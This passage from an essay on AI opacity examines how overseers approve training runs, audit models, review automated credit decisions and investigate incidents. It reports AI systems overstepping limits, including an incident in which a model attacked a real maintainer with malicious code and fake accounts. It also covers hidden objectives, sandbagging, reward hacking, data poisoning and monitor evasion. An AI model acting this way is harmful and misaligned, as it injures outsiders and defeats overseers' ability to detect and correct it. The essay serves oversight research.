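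The authorities can also retrain Mary, suspend her or take away her licence. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a model, but they cannot hold it responsible, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built, approved or used it. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can bear their share without understanding the algorithm, as they already do with MRI scanners. That is reasonable if the doctors have good evidence of when the system fails. Eric's hospital might be able to defend its decision without explaining the network, but it would have to show which version it used to diagnose him and how that version had performed on patients like him.

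## Which oversight tasks each kind of opacity hinders

The kind of opacity that hinders an overseer depends on the task, and so does the evidence that can compensate for it. The hospital that has to defend Eric's diagnosis must explain one output of a trained network, while whoever approved the training had to decide before there was a network to examine.

### Approving a training run

Someone approving a training run must judge what the proposed data, starting model and settings will produce. This difficulty is closer to Stein and Raidl's learning opacity than to Søgaard's training opacity, because people often can't tell even roughly where a set-up will lead. Søgaard's definition concerns tracing finished parameters back to the data behind them, and before the run there are no finished parameters or logs to examine.

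Inference opacity would remain even if that obstacle disappeared. If a perfect simulator could compute the final weights before training began, the approver would still need to find out how a model with those weights behaves.

Reading a dataset can show that it contains medical records the developer has no right to use, or answers to tests that evaluators plan to run later. The approver can then insist that the developer remove them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An approver who has checked a filtered dataset therefore still knows little about what the model will be able to do once other people have trained it further.

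Nobody can read all the training data for a large model, and a sample can easily miss what matters. If someone plants 250 harmful documents among 10 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing any of them. Software can scan every document, but only for signs that somebody has thought of. This matters in practice because joint work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in 2025 that corrupting a model by planting data may be easier than researchers had believed.

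Someone who reads all the training data before approving it could still be wrong about how it will affect the particular model being trained. In one experiment, lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats passed that preference on to another model trained on them.

Trial runs are better evidence because they show what a similar set-up produced. They have to be smaller or shorter than the real run to be worth doing, and an occasional fault may not appear if only a few are done. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten will be absent from all of three trial runs 73% of the time. Forecasts like those of Chen and colleagues can help an approver decide which datasets need a trial run, but they are not accurate enough to replace one.

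The approver can also give permission in stages. The developer trains up to a certain checkpoint, evaluators test the model, and the approver decides whether to continue. This replaces part of the forecast with observation. The tests can still miss problems, because a stage of training can prepare a model for a bad behaviour that appears only after later training. Developers already gather some evidence during training. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes the monitoring of training environments and training data in its evidence about risk.

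Approval is also the easiest time to require records, some of which can't be recovered later. The approver can ask for the full log needed for an exact replay, and for saved checkpoints, which help show when a behaviour appeared. For the small language model in *One Model, Two Paths*, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates would take about 9 gigabytes in total, a thousandth of the space needed to save one at every update. If tests showed that a behaviour appeared between two checkpoints, investigators could start with the 32,000 stretches of text used in training between them. They might also have to examine earlier text, since the effect of those stretches depends on what the model had already learned.

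### Examining a finished model

An evaluator must judge what a model will do on untested inputs and whether it hides any tendencies, so the main obstacle is inference opacity in its general form. Knowing how the model was trained doesn't remove this obstacle, but it can help the evaluator decide what to look for.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether such a search could succeed. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three could inspect its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it inputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with more access found the objective and the fourth did not.

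The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, sparse autoencoders and prompts meant to elicit information the model had learned to withhold. One technique was to have the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to withhold information in its own replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

One team's failure is weak evidence about how much access matters, since the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. But training data would help if it contained documents describing a fault, because an auditor who found them could test a specific hypothesis without understanding the weights. The data would help much less with a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

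Auditors did badly in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide how capable they are. One team trained five language models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead a second team that had to identify the sandbagging models.

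The auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

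Reading internal activity worked better than reading answers. It correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, but the odd habits also set off false alarms. Training was more useful still, since a single correct worked answer from a test restored both sandbaggers to full performance on it. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

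An evaluator who needs to know whether a model can help with a dangerous task may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because they can train it on a few correct answers and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may have been easier to restore than models that underperform without being trained to. Their game also had only one team of auditors, whose opponents had trained the models specifically to fool them.

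Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI agents as auditors and tested them on the model from the 2025 audit. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models had each behaviour, two trained on example conversations and two on documents describing it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly against confessing.

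The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings of raw text, which the model under study then continued. Tools that read or changed internal activity were less effective than this tool, though some helped with the easier models.

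The agent did not always follow up relevant evidence that its tools found. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features connected with the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases a tool distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools, so these figures are not a limit on what inspection can achieve.

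Success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. How strongly a failed search suggests that a model has no hidden behaviour therefore depends on the model's training and the tool used. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the search never raises a false alarm. For a model in the easiest group, one failed search with the best tool, which succeeded 86.6% of the time there, lowers that chance to about 12%. For a model in the hardest group, one failed search with an average tool lowers it only to about 44%.

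An evaluator who reports that a search found nothing should therefore say how often the same search finds faults that researchers have planted. That rate is hard to estimate for a commercial model, since nobody knows which planted faults resemble the ones that ordinary training might produce. Planted faults may be easier to find, because they come from brief fine-tuning that leaves clear traces. None of the tools in this comparison gave the agent the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much that access would have helped.

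### Reviewing a single decision

For someone reviewing a refused loan, inference opacity usually matters far more than training opacity. Training opacity matters when the applicant complains that the bank used data it had no right to use, or when the reviewer suspects the same fault affects other people.

European law has begun to specify what an explanation must contain. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in February 2025 (case C-203/22). According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not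 enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation.

The Court's point about the algorithm is the same as Duede's about printing the weights. The Court also held that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A bank can work this out for any network, however opaque, by changing an applicant's details and running the model again.

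Such what-if tests can mislead if they change only one detail at a time. Suppose a model approves a loan for anyone who earns at least €30,000, and also for anyone who earns at least €24,000 and has missed no more than one payment. An applicant earns €20,000 and has missed two payments. Raising her income to €30,000 would get her the loan, but wiping out her missed payments would not. One fewer missed payment would reduce the income she needs by €6,000, but she might conclude from these tests that her missed payments made no difference. A reviewer who knows the rule can see this interaction at once, whereas a reviewer of a neural network has to find it by trial. With 20 details, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to try, and each detail can be changed by different amounts.

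What-if tests show which changes to the input would alter the output, but not how the model reached its original output, so they may not always satisfy the duty to describe the procedure "actually applied". They will probably be enough for many applicants, who want to know what they could change or whether the bank had a detail wrong. They are less useful to someone who thinks the model relied on a factor it should not have used, unless the reviewer thinks to test that factor.

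The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are involved. These rules can remove secrecy, but they do not make a large network easier to understand.

These rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation and apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court interpreted this broadly in 2023, holding that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox.

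The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can demand this explanation from the organisation that made the decision, even if a person took the final step.

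Most of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the same dates.

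Article 53 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document the training process and publish a summary of the content they used. It has applied to new models since August 2025. A novelist may be able to learn from the summary whether a developer used a certain collection of books, but it would not help a loan applicant understand a refusal. It also leaves out the order of the data and the effect of any particular text, so it reduces only the training opacity that comes from secrecy.

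| Rule | What it provides | Opacity it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| C-203/22 | An account of how a decision used a person's data | Inference opacity for one output, and secrecy |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret outputs | Inference opacity in general |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to notice problems, override the system and stop it | Inference opacity, partly by giving people control instead of an explanation |
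| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Inference opacity for one output |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of training and a public summary of its content | Training opacity, as far as it comes from secrecy or missing records |

When a reviewer can't explain why a model refused a loan, a loan officer can decide the case again from the file, without looking at the model's output, and give reasons. This doesn't explain the model's refusal, but it gives the applicant a decision that someone can defend. It is slow, so a bank could offer it only to applicants who object.

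### Investigating an incident

Both kinds of opacity can get in an investigator's way, as an incident at AISI shows.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when they had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

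The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation was that it had made a factual mistake. If so, correct information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a summary of the work so far replaces the full record, which would otherwise become too long for the model to process. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They ran each version 25 times. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's commands,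 so nothing reached the real internet.

The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even this instruction didn't always work. But the drop from 25 runs to 3 shows that the model wasn't ignoring the summary. It usually stopped when the summary contained a prohibition, and carried on when the summary only made clear that a real person would be harmed.

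This is good evidence about causes, of a kind no one could get from a human suspect. The researchers changed one part of the input, kept the rest and watched the result. They found that missing information about the maintainer was not necessary for the attack. The result doesn't show that the model's mistaken *conclusion* about the maintainer was irrelevant, because the researchers couldn't directly edit what the model inferred, and Mythos 5 sometimes still concluded that the maintainer was simulated after the summary had said otherwise.

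They also stopped the model at the same point and asked whether an attack would harm a real person. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer correctly more often than not, though it attacked just as often when left to continue. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour. The size of the gap depended on the question's wording, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A direct question puts a model in a new situation, so its answer may not show what it would have concluded while working. When the researchers repeated a question about the maintainer after every step in one set of replays, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

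Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured that conclusion. Less capable Claude models used them less often, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended towards whatever conclusion let it finish its task. That describes the pattern fairly, but it rests on the model's written reasoning and answers. Inference opacity remains, because these may not match the computation that produced the attack.

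The replays show even less about why training produced such a model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded convenient conclusions when these helped the model complete tasks. Testing this would require training similar models with and without such rewards, or tracing the behaviour back to particular parts of training. The institute lacks the necessary information about Anthropic's training. Anthropic has it, but might still be unable to settle the question because attribution methods have worked well only for short training runs.

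Comparing versions doesn't settle it either. In a further test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or the newer Claude models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. They raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Replays have the same weakness when a model notices that its surroundings are artificial, so the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident.

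Investigators have to find an incident before they can explain it, so they need records of how people used the model as well as how the developer trained it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, which found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A set of transcripts that the search had missed contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such searches may miss incidents. In one of Anthropic's cases, its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

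Preventing a repeat of the incident may take less understanding than explaining its cause. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Such a barrier works whether the cause is a factual mistake or motivated reasoning, provided the model can't get around it. It is harder to apply to a model whose job requires the internet, so the unanswered questions about training matter more for that model.

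| Task | Question | Opacity in the way | Evidence that can stand in for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run | What will this data and set-up produce? | Learning opacity, then inference opacity | Trial runs, forecasts, tests at each stage of training |
| Examining a finished model | What will the model do on untried inputs? | Inference opacity in general | Searches with a known success rate on planted faults, clues from the training data, training on correct answers |
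| Reviewing a single decision | Why did this person get this output, and should it stand? | Inference opacity for one output | What-if tests, error rates for similar cases, a fresh decision by a person |
| Investigating an incident | What caused this, and what would prevent it? | Both training opacity and inference opacity | Replays with one thing changed, stored transcripts, training logs, repeated training |
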